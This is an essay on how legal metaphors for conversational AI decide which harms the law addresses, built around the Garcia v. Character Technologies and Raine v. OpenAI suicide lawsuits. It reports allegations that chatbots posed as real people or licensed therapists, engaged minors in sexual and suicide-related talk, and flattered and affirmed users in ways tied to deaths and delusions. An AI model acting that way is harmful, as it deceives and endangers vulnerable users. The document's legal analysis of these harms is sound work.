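# How the choice of regulatory metaphor decides which AI harms get addressed

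## What a regulatory metaphor is

A regulatory metaphor is a familiar thing that lawmakers, judges and officials use as a model when deciding how to regulate an unfamiliar one. People have compared conversational AI, meaning software that answers in ordinary language, to a manufactured product, a publisher, a medical device, a drug and a vehicle. The choice of metaphor matters because manufacturers, publishers and drug companies already have different legal duties.

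Megan Garcia alleges that her son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, in April 2023, when he was 14. Over the next ten months he grew attached to a character that imitated Daenerys Targaryen, from the television series *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without it. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after last exchanging messages with the character. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted her allegations as true only to decide whether the case could go ahead.

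The questions people ask about this death depend on what they think the app is. If it is a product, the question is whether it was defective, and Garcia pointed to the missing age check and to characters that stammered like people and insisted they were real. If its output is speech, the question is whether the First Amendment protects it, as the defendants argued. But one character Setzer talked to was labeled a licensed therapist, and Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had allowed the unlicensed practice of psychotherapy. On that view, the conversations were bad treatment. She also cited reports that users spend more than two hours a day on the app, which raises the question of dose, as with a drug. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, placed the case among the "online addiction" suits.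 Garcia also reminded the senators that Congress had once acted on cars without seatbelts. If the app is like a car, the first question is who was driving: the boy, the user who wrote the character's description, or the company whose model produced its words.

### Frame, legal category and package

A regulatory metaphor, or frame, is the familiar thing that people treat a new technology as when they decide how to regulate it. A legal category is a class in a statute or case law, such as "product" or "device", with fixed rules for whatever falls into it. The package is what comes with the category: the harms it recognises, who owes which duty, who enforces the duty, and the remedy.

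Product liability in Florida shows what a package contains. The harm it covers is injury from a defect. The duty falls on the manufacturer, the seller and the supplier of any defective component, which is how Garcia could also sue Google. The injured person enforces it by suing for damages, and under strict liability need not prove that the maker was careless. In the United States, mental health software falls under two different packages. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi et al., 2026) explains that the Food and Drug Administration strictly regulates clinical tools as medical devices, while the Federal Trade Commission regulates well-being tools rather lightly as consumer technology, even though the benefits and risks of the two kinds overlap in practice.

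A frame can support an argument about a legal category without becoming a category itself. In her written argument, Garcia described the app as a parrot that generates predicted responses without understanding them, as Law360 reports in *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. She used the image to argue that the app's outputs are not protected speech, since a parrot's noises express nobody's ideas.

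A legal category can also cover less than the frame behind it. Judge Anne Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not from ideas or expressions within it. Someone who thinks of the app as a product thinks of the whole app that way. The legal category covered the missing age check, but the ruling left open how a complaint about the characters' words alone would be treated.

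### Metaphor, legal analogy and statutory definition

A metaphor implies a likeness between two unlike things and leaves the listener to work out what follows, while a legal analogy has to state why the likeness matters to the rule. The defendants in Florida compared talking with a character to playing against computer-controlled figures in video games and to meeting people on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection. Conway was not persuaded. She wrote that her decision turned on how the app resembled those media, and the defendants had shown only that a resemblance existed. The Supreme Court had explained why the likeness mattered for video games, which communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot much as books and films do.

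Elsewhere in the same order, Conway accepted an analogy between the company and a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to defend its customers' rights, because in both cases restricting the supplier would cut customers off from what they wanted to receive.

A statutory definition lists features rather than making a comparison. *CA SB243*, a 2025 California statute, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over time. The choice of features still affects which chatbots the law covers. New York's earlier statute mentions a chatbot's ability to remember a user's history or send unprompted messages. California's definition leaves these out, and the Future of Privacy Forum, in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*,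 considers it slightly broader for that reason.

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is conversational AI that a company sells for no single use. A companion chatbot is one that a company offers for an ongoing personal relationship with the user, or one capable of such a relationship; statutes differ on the exact wording. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that California exempts customer-service bots and stand-alone voice assistants, but that outside the exemptions a chatbot's purpose does not decide whether it is a companion, so a general-purpose chatbot could legally be one. The alleged harms also overlap. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a teenager's parents made allegations about ChatGPT similar to Garcia's. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a product liability suit by a North Carolina couple who allege that Gemini, on a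 school laptop, drew their 13-year-old daughter into a life-threatening obsession.

### Where metaphors act

Comparisons can influence policy long before a case reaches a judge. Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, gathered 55 comparisons for AI in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023) and identified five stages at which they have this influence.

The earliest stage is invention, where some scholars credit the phrase "computer on wheels" with keeping engineers and investors interested in electric cars during a slump in the early 2000s. At the second stage, a comparison influences who studies a technology's effects, as when the likeness between software code and legal text drew in lawyers. The third stage is setting the political agenda. Campaigners who emphasized the injuries from blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines helped to get both banned,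 though the same approach has done less against autonomous weapons. At the fourth stage, when officials weigh their options, a comparison makes some problems and policy tools more prominent. Early debates on nanotechnology, for example, relied heavily on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms. Officials who call AI a product will turn to product-safety law, which Maas thinks may miss both risks that arise during development and damage to fundamental rights that nobody would call a consumer harm.

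The fifth stage is legislation and judgment. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the software a collage tool, which suggests copying. Others answered that it is more like an inspector who measures every picture in a gallery, which suggests either fair use or no copyright question.

Maas relies mainly on other scholars' case histories, which are better evidence that a metaphor was present when people made a decision than that it caused the decision. He grants that a metaphor's influence is not absolute, and cites an experiment in which changing the metaphor shrank a majority without reversing it.

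Maas sorts the 55 analogies by what they describe: what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works (an agent, autocomplete), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a mirror), what they use it for (a companion, a judge, a weapon) and what side effects it has (a pollutant). Most have no body of law behind them. A lawyer can't base a case on the idea that AI is an alien mind, for example, even though that idea may well influence a senator. Of the five comparisons in the opening paragraph, only "product" appears in the list under its own name. This is probably because Maas surveyed talk about AI in general, while publishers, drugs and medical devices come up when people talk about chatbots specifically.

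Scholars disagree about whether this borrowing is a fault. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power around AI, describes an "analogy trap" in which policymakers see AI sometimes as a tool under product liability, sometimes as infrastructure under safety regulation, and sometimes as an intermediary under platform rules, so their measures become fragmented. Maas argues that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suited to some purpose, and that the sensible course is to ask what each one hides. The Florida order gives Maas some support, because Conway treated the app's design differently from its words, and that division followed what Garcia had complained of. But the order also supports the concern about fragmentation, since a conversation that harms someone involves both the design and the words.

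### Rules before sale and liability after harm

Packages differ in when they take effect. Some set requirements that the maker must meet before sale, which for some goods include getting a regulator's permission, known as premarket approval. Liability applies after someone is harmed, when that person can sue and try to prove that the maker is responsible. A regulator may also collect reports of harm while goods are on sale, known as post-market surveillance, and act on them without waiting for a lawsuit.

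Rules that apply before a product is sold can prevent a harm altogether, but only if they cover the product. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a study of how design decisions affect the legal status of health chatbots in the European Union, cites a count of 1,055 customised health chatbots. As of September 2024, none had approval as a medical device in the European Union, the United States or Australia, although 59% played the part of a medical expert, some with "Doctor" or "Therapist" in their names. The count does not establish that all of them needed approval.

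Liability does not require approval before a product is released, and it can reach harms that no regulator foresaw. But it is slow and needs a victim who can sue. Garcia filed in October 2024 and in May 2025 won the ruling that let most of her claims proceed. The parties reported a settlement in January 2026 and ended the case for good on 15 October, according to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of court dockets on an app maker's website. Moen found that, as of 25 October, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy protection three days before the case ended, and the company's own announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), blames "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The lawsuits may have hurt the company considerably, but no court ruled on whether the app's design caused Setzer's death.

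### Seven harms and five frames

To compare frames, we need to apply each one to the same set of harms. The seven harms here differ in who suffers them and in how easy they are to prove.

1. A user commits self-harm or suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.
2. A user comes to depend on a chatbot emotionally and withdraws from other people.
3. A chatbot gives wrong medical advice, and the user acts on it.
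4. A chatbot produces a false and damaging statement about a named person.
5. A chatbot helps a user who goes on to injure someone else.
6. A chatbot moves the opinions of a great many users, each by a small amount.
7. A company collects the intimate details that users confide to its chatbot.

False statements and help to attackers injure people who may never have used a chatbot. The shift of opinion does little harm to each person but a lot in total, so no single user has a loss worth suing over. Emotional dependence is harder to establish. Cooper and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and socialised less, but that is a correlation within the trial, and lonely people may talk to it more. On intimate data, Garcia told the senators that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because the company claimed them as trade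 secrets.

Each of the five frames has an existing body of law behind it:

- A product is a thing that a company designs and sells, and answers for if a defect injures someone.
- A publisher puts words before the public, and its responsibility depends on whose words they are and whether the law protects them.
- A medical device is an instrument for diagnosis or treatment, and a regulator may have to approve it before sale.
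- A drug is a substance that can help or harm according to the dose and the person who takes it.
- A vehicle is a dangerous but useful machine, subject to safety standards and to rules about whoever is in control of it.

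## Whether the comparison really decides anything

Each of the five frames fits Character.AI in some respect, and Garcia used several of them herself. It doesn't follow that picking one over another changes which harms anyone deals with. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A new technology fits no existing legal category exactly.
2. More than one category is open.
3. Each category carries a different package.
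4. Neither the facts nor the interests of the parties fully settle the choice between categories.

If all four are true, the choice of category helps to determine which harms the law addresses.

### What the premises establish

Digital currency illustrates the first three premises. According to *The Digital Gorilla*, US authorities treat Bitcoin and similar assets as property for federal tax, as commodities under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and as securities when they meet the legal test for an investment contract. British courts and regulators moved between several descriptions before recognizing a new form of property.

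Maas's *AI is Like…* collects comparisons for personal data that show more clearly how much metaphors can differ in what they imply. If data is like oil, it belongs to whoever extracts it, and nobody asks how they obtained it. If it is like sunlight, everyone should share it, and individual privacy counts for less. If it is like labor, the people who generate it have a claim to own it. So a user who has confided in a chatbot has a strong complaint under the labor comparison and hardly any under the sunlight one.

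The conclusion has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, changing the comparison changes which harms the law addresses, even when the technology, the evidence and the parties stay the same. On the weak reading, the comparison only makes some harms more likely to get attention, and precedent, politics and evidence also count. Bitcoin is evidence against the strong reading, because an asset can fall into three categories at once, so putting it in one need not exclude the harms that another covers.

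The argument also has a gap. Choosing a legal category settles the package of rules almost automatically, because statutes and past rulings attach the rules to the category. But a frame doesn't settle the category in the same way. Even if facts and interests leave the choice partly open, a judge's politics, the order in which cases arrive, or one lawyer's skill could decide it. The four premises show that the category matters. To show that the metaphor matters too, we need a fifth premise, that hearing a comparison moves people toward one response rather than another. Psychologists have tested something close to this.

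### Crime as a beast and crime as a virus

In the best-known test, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (*Metaphors We Think With*, 2011) gave 485 students at two Californian universities a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The statistics were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, and social reform, such as better schools or more jobs.

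For four more experiments Thibodeau and Boroditsky recruited people online, cut the metaphor to a single word and varied where the word appeared.

| Where the metaphor appeared | What people did | People recruited | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the paragraph | Proposed a solution | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| One word, first sentence | Proposed a solution | 347 | 71% | 54% |
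| In a synonym task before the paragraph | Proposed a solution | 312 | 64% | 65% |
| One word, first sentence | Chose an issue to investigate | 185 | 40% | 22% |
| One word, last sentence | Chose an issue to investigate | 190 | 31% | 36% |

The word "beast" or "virus" made no difference when people only gave a synonym for it before reading, so the effect does not come from having beasts or viruses in mind. It also made no difference when it appeared in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor gives readers a structure for what they read next. If that is right, the first comparison offered for a new technology may influence people more than later ones. Readers were mostly unaware of the metaphor's influence. Only 3% of the students said it had influenced them most, and the vast majority pointed to the crime figures.

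Whether the metaphor reversed the majority in this experiment or, as Maas notes, only shrank it depends on how one counts the answers. In the second experiment, many people had simply asked for more police. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified those answers by what each person thought police officers were for, 59% of beast readers and 37% of virus readers supported enforcement, so the majority did reverse. They also found that the metaphor moved support for enforcement by 18 to 22 points in the single-word experiments where it worked, while Republicans differed from everyone else by only eight.

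The design had two weaknesses. No participants read a neutral version, so the results can't show whether the beast metaphor increased support for enforcement or the virus metaphor reduced it. Participants also didn't state a preference before reading. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found the effect again when people chose from a list of solutions, but Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, suspected another explanation.

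Steen and colleagues ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, and added a version that read "Crime is a problem" to the beast and virus versions. In half of the texts they replaced phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could extend either metaphor. In the first two experiments, people ranked five policies before and after reading, and they moved toward enforcement whichever version they had read. The metaphor had no effect in any of the four experiments. Steen and colleagues acknowledged that the first three, with about 250 people each, could have missed a small effect, so the fourth had 1,026. On a scale from 0 for reform to 2 for enforcement, beast readers averaged 1.05, virus readers 1.09 and problem readers 1.10.

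The reply depended on how to classify one of the five policies, which combined neighborhood watch programs with community outreach. Steen and colleagues had counted it as enforcement, as the earlier studies did. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, found that Americans had come to see it more as reform. On a scale from 0 for reform to 100 for enforcement, an earlier sample had rated it 59, and a 2014 sample rated it 37. Using the new classification, they recounted the first choices of people in the fourth experiment who had read the original text with one of the metaphors. Beast readers now favored enforcement by about five points more than virus readers did. When those answers were pooled with a new experiment on 526 people and counted the old way, virus readers appeared to favor enforcement more. The result is fragile, even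 if the new classification is better, because its direction depends on how one answer is classified.

Their other new experiment is more convincing because it left that policy out. In it, 521 people chose between street patrols and school reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read the beast metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. The difference is statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.039), and it is much smaller than the political gap in the same sample, where 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's own later data therefore do not support the earlier claim that a metaphor can outweigh party.

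Showing how metaphors work in general requires evidence from more than one invented city. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, pooled 91 experiments on political messages, with 34,783 participants. They left out the 2011 study because it had no neutral version. On average, a metaphor moved people by 0.11 standard deviations in the direction it implied. If opinions follow a bell curve, the typical reader of a metaphor ends up further in that direction than about 54% of those who read the neutral version. Journal articles reported larger effects (0.13) than dissertations, conference papers and book chapters did (0.05). That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it suggests that 0.11 may be a little high.

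The average combines an effect of 0.04 for messages in which only the words were metaphorical with an effect of 0.22 for messages that followed the logic of a comparison throughout. Election coverage does the latter when it dwells on the candidates' tactics, as if reporting a war, without necessarily using military words. A regulatory metaphor is more like the election coverage, since a lawyer who calls a chatbot a product goes on to talk about defects, warnings and manufacturers. But a message of that kind also gives people different things to think about, and they may be responding to those rather than to the comparison.

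Brugman and colleagues also found that metaphors had a larger effect on beliefs (0.29), such as who is to blame, than on attitudes (0.10), which include policy preferences. Metaphors seem to change how people understand a problem more than what they want done about it.

All this supports the weak reading. A shift of a few points can change an outcome only where opinion was already almost evenly divided.

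### Metaphors for AI

Recent work on AI mostly measures how people perceive the technology. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans to complete a sentence beginning "AI is like", and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They grouped the answers under 20 dominant metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. People's metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer over the period. The metaphors, together with the warmth, competence and human likeness they implied, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. But the survey measured trust and willingness to use AI, not support for regulation. It also cannot show whether the metaphors influenced trust, because people who already distrust AI may well choose metaphors such as a thief.

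An experiment can deal with that problem. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 815 American participants, 718 of whom read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read a version saying that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and others read a version saying that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms, and gave their views on human control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society. When both technologies were taken together, the evidence favored no difference between the two versions on every measure except one, where it was inconclusive.

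The other 97 participants, who read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, ended with a worse opinion of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but blamed users and developers about as much as before. Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may respond more to a text's content than to its style, though they allow that repeated exposure could have effects that a single sitting does not. Blame is the study's closest measure to law, and the human-like wording did not shift it toward or away from developers either. But the researchers did not ask participants whether they supported any rule.

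*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an older experiment in a nationally representative survey, is closer to policy because it asked about developing, funding and banning AI. People who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box, and adding pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. This shows that framing can change opinion on a ban. But "Pandora's box" is more a warning than a category, and accepting it doesn't help anyone choose between product law and drug law.

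Studies that measure support for regulation tend to vary things other than the metaphor. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests whether people prefer rules that put safety before innovation, rules written by governments rather than companies, and international rules over national ones. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), "framing" means a respondent's own view of AI as a risk, an opportunity or both. Support for legal requirements in that study depended largely on whether people thought existing rules were adequate. This is a correlation between survey answers, and it would look the same whether the framing shaped the policy view or some earlier experience shaped both.

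### Three objections

Someone could accept all these experiments and still deny that frames matter, because nobody assigns metaphors at random outside a laboratory. Maas notes that social media companies have resisted the label "media company" and call themselves technology companies. In the Florida case, Garcia needed the court to see a product and the defendants needed it to see protected speech, and each side found a comparison to match. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) says that interested parties choose metaphors strategically. Calling AI development a race, for example, stresses speed at the expense of safety. If we can predict the frame from who benefits and the result from who is stronger, then the frame does not explain the result.

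Interests account well for the frames that parties propose, but less well for the one a court accepts. In Florida the two sides had opposite interests, and Conway, who had no stake in the case, gave neither everything it asked for. Companies also have to argue from the categories that exist, and none could ask for a publisher's protections if publishers had none. Companies' resistance to a label may suggest that it has consequences, though they may simply be cautious.

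The objection is stronger for legislatures. Legislators don't have to be neutral, and some harms have no organized group to propose a frame for them. For example, people whose opinions a chatbot has shifted slightly are unlikely to lobby about it. When one well-funded side supplies both the metaphor and the political pressure, it may be impossible to tell which one influenced the outcome.

Lawyers might object instead that judges look at what a thing does, whatever people call it, as Conway did with the video-game comparison. On this view, a chatbot's function settles its category, the five frames are only shorthand, and the fourth premise is false.

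Most things, however, have several functions. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences for whether the weapons are legal. Each comparison also matches something the weapon does. A judge still has to decide which function the rule is about, and often does so by comparison. Maas gives several reasons why courts rely on analogy: familiar categories come to mind first, stretching an old rule is often easier than making a new one, and judges can settle a case without reopening first principles.

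Even so, the objection weakens the argument from psychology. The online participants in the 2011 crime study spent five or six minutes on a survey. A judge reads arguments from both sides, often over months, and gives reasons that a higher court can check. A single word would probably have less effect under those conditions, and none of the crime experiments tested judges.

The objection I find hardest to dismiss on the argument's behalf would be the legislative one, since a legislature doesn't have to classify anything.

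A lawmaker can name a harm and attach a duty to it without using a metaphor. California's statute, for example, defines a companion chatbot by its features and doesn't compare it to anything else. This approach creates a new category with its own rules, so the argument's other premises no longer apply.

Maas replies that a definition without a metaphor can still frame the issue. Courts in many countries read legal terms in their ordinary meaning, so a judge may understand "frontier AI" differently from the experts who coined it. This shows that wording matters, but not that the wording relies on a metaphor. A better reply is that a new law still needs duties, an enforcer and a remedy, and its drafters may copy these from laws they already know. We can check whether they do by reading the statutes. But the objection succeeds against the strong reading, because if lawmakers can list the harms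 they want to address, the list doesn't depend on a comparison.

### Telling influence from correlation

Much writing on political metaphor infers effects from texts. Stone complains that analysts often invent a new classification for each study, identify metaphors subjectively, and borrow experiments from other fields to make their claims look firmer. Borrowing experiments is risky because a test of a mild metaphor is little evidence of how a harsh one works in a speech. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that text analysts typically examine more negative and extreme metaphors than experimenters use.

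Legal history offers better evidence when a technology changes category while the facts and the parties stay much the same, as may have happened with tobacco, broadband and social media. If officials start addressing a harm after the change, and the evidence about that harm is no stronger than before, the new category probably made the difference. If a new government took office in the same month, it is much harder to tell which change was responsible. Two courts putting the same chatbot in different categories on similar facts would be a similar test.

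A decision is even stronger evidence that the category mattered when a judge or regulator accepts that a harm is real and wants to act, but concludes that the category gives them no power to do so. Neither their sympathies nor their interests can explain that result. For an ordinary ruling, one can remove the comparison and check whether the remaining reasons still support the outcome. By that test, the comparison with video games mattered in the Florida case, because Conway's decision depended on how well the comparison held.

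The most direct evidence would come from an experiment that neither Hou and colleagues nor *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* attempted. Researchers would give each participant, a judge or legislative staff member, one description of the same chatbot, either as a product, a publisher, a medical device, a drug or a vehicle, or in neutral terms. Participants would all see the same seven harms and hear a rival comparison, as they would in a real dispute, before saying which harms the law should address and how. If the comparison decides which harms get addressed, participants who saw the chatbot described as a drug should leave false statements about a named person off their list. If it only influences the choice, they should still list that harm, but lower down.

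## The chatbot as a product

Families who sue chatbot companies over a death or a mental breakdown usually plead product liability. To win, they have to show that the chatbot is a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

### How a product claim works

Many American courts start from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1965. Section 402A gives examples of products, including a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term, as the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted in Garcia's case. The institute's later *Restatement (Third)* defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. It also covers other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them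 in a similar enough way. Under that definition, software that people use over the internet can qualify only by meeting this similarity test.

A product can have three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one unit, such as a bottle with a cracked neck. This kind hardly matters for chatbots, because a company gives most of its users the same model. A design defect affects every unit. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger that the maker knew or should have known about.

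Under the consumer-expectations test, one of two tests courts use for design defects, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Florida's Supreme Court reaffirmed this test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015). It works well for a chair that collapses, but few people have settled expectations about months of conversation with a machine. The test can also favor a company whose product has well-known faults. Once everyone knows that chatbots flatter their users, a chatbot that harms someone through flattery may be roughly as safe as an ordinary user would expect, and so not defective under this test.

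Under the risk-utility test, a court compares the danger that a safer design would remove with the added expense and lost usefulness of that design. Many states require the injured person to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. California's rules are more favorable to plaintiffs. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), plaintiffs there can use either test, and once they show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

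Causation is hard to prove in suicide cases because courts have often treated suicide as the person's own independent act. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference. A Florida plaintiff who ignored the label, or who already knew the danger, loses on this point. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks, and Judge Conway did not require her to show that she usually heeded warnings.

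A plaintiff who wins receives money for medical costs, lost income and suffering, and after a death the family can claim for its own loss. Damages don't oblige a company to change its product, though it may do so to avoid paying them again.

### A risk-utility example

Suppose users of a chatbot have 100,000 long conversations about self-harm in a year, and a serious injury follows 20 of them. The company could have the chatbot end such conversations and display a crisis line's phone number. Or it could have the chatbot keep talking, refuse to discuss methods, and offer to connect the user to a trained person. All figures here and in the table are invented.

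| Invented figures, per year | End the conversation | Keep talking and offer a person |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries prevented | 12 | 9 |
| Serious injuries caused | 5 | 1 |
| Net injuries prevented | 7 | 8 |
| Value at $5 million per injury | $35 million | $40 million |
| Cost to the company and users | $2.6 million | $6 million |
| Balance | $32.4 million | $34 million |

Of the $2.6 million cost of ending conversations, $2 million is for engineering. The other $600,000 is a loss of $20 to each of 30,000 users, such as novelists and grieving relatives, whom the chatbot cuts off even though they were in no danger.

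On these figures the existing design is defective, because either change would do far more good than it costs. A jury would weigh the same considerations without filling in a table. But the result depends heavily on how many people come to harm because the chatbot ended the conversation during a crisis. If that number were 12 instead of 5, ending conversations would prevent no injuries on balance and would still cost $2.6 million. Neither the family nor a company that has never tried the cut-off can know the number, so the burden of proof may decide the case. The company would lose in California, where it has to justify its design, but the family would lose in a state where the plaintiff has to prove that a reasonable alternative existed.

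The table also shows that a good safety measure can be of little use to a plaintiff. Offering users a trained person to talk to has the better balance, but it prevents only 9 of the 20 injuries. A family has to show that the safer design would more likely than not have saved their relative, and 9 in 20 is less than half. They would need evidence from the conversation, such as the user having asked to talk to someone.

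### What the Florida court decided

In Garcia's case, the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, and she replied that it had some aspects of a service and many of a product. Section 402A does not define "product", so Conway looked at how other courts had treated intangible things. Courts generally do not count ideas, images or words as products. In one case, a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game was not a product because the harm came from its expressive ideas. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), however, a Florida trial court held that Lyft's app was a product. A Lyft driver had struck the plaintiff, who blamed the app for distracting the driver, and the claim did not depend on any idea in the app.

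Garcia complained about the app's content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and about its design. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway reasoned that even if the conversations ultimately harmed Setzer, they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it.

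Lawyers have described this holding in different ways. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) write that the court agreed with Garcia that the app was a product, and see a "switch in mindset from service to product". The law firm Morrison Foerster titled its note *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* reports, more carefully, that the app is a product so long as the defect arises from its design. That reading is correct. Conway did not hold that chatbots in general are products, or that this one was defective.

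But the broad reading has some merit, because Conway's reasoning could extend further than her holding. Everything a chatbot writes depends on how its makers designed it. A court can separate a video game's software from its story because a person wrote the story. A chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user results from a design choice, its training, but consists entirely of what the chatbot writes. Product liability covers most harmful conversations if a court calls the habit a design feature, but little beyond the age check if the court calls it expression. Conway did not have to choose, because Garcia had alleged enough ordinary defects.

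The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the characters' output was speech, but she did not rule that the output has no protection.

Garcia had also sued over the same conversations for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Conway dismissed that claim in the same order because in Florida it typically requires offensive physical contact, and Setzer and the characters interacted only on a screen. She added that the conduct was not directed at Garcia, who was not present. The same judge therefore let one claim proceed and dismissed another on the same facts because the legal categories had different requirements. The case over Setzer's death continued because Garcia had brought claims in several categories. Her complaint that the company had profited from her son's personal data also went ahead, as a claim for unjust enrichment, which does not require a defect.

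In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early, and the parties settled before a jury or a higher court could consider her distinction between design and ideas. Other judges may follow her but don't have to. Eric Goldman's blog had warned when the order came out that such early wins might give plaintiffs false hope.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide. In August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. In their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, they plead strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. They also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a judge to order a company to change its conduct. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the Raines, like Garcia, describe the chatbot as a consumer product, not a service.

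The alleged defects are features that millions of people use. Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI* lists them: a memory that stores personal details, a human-like and reassuring tone, a tendency to mirror and affirm the user's emotions, prompts that keep a conversation going, and availability at any hour. The Raines call the outcome the "predictable result of deliberate design choices". Most of these features also have an obvious use. Memory, for example, saves people from repeating themselves, and many users like a warm tone. A court applying the risk-utility test would have to ask how much each feature adds to ChatGPT's value.

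The Raines argue that OpenAI already had a safer alternative. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that the company blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI can't easily argue that blocking was technically impossible or too expensive. It could still argue that refusing to talk to a suicidal teenager might do harm, unlike refusing to print a song.

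OpenAI responded in November 2025 by denying that ChatGPT had caused the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also blamed unforeseeable or improper use. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the part of the filing that relies on the terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

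OpenAI's misuse defense looks weak. Misuse generally defeats a product claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and companies tend to prohibit things because they expect people to do them. OpenAI also says ChatGPT pointed Raine to help more than 100 times. If so, the company had prepared it for conversations with suicidal users and can hardly call such conversations unforeseeable. OpenAI's denial of causation is a more serious obstacle to the lawsuit. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts would not excuse a company that made his condition worse, but they make it harder to establish how much ChatGPT contributed.

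*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding. In November 2025, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs or families asked the California courts to bring their suits and *Raine* before one judge, under the name "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation". Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, 2026, and added four newer suits, bringing the total to twelve. The proceeding's official title is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). OpenAI supported the coordination, and the Raines opposed it.

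Five of the original eight suits concern deaths. In the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin allege that ChatGPT gave them delusional disorders. The plaintiffs in all eight blame the same model, GPT-4o. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin say his decline began with the upgrade to that model. This may help their case, because if his decline did begin with the upgrade, the previous version is an alternative design that already existed.

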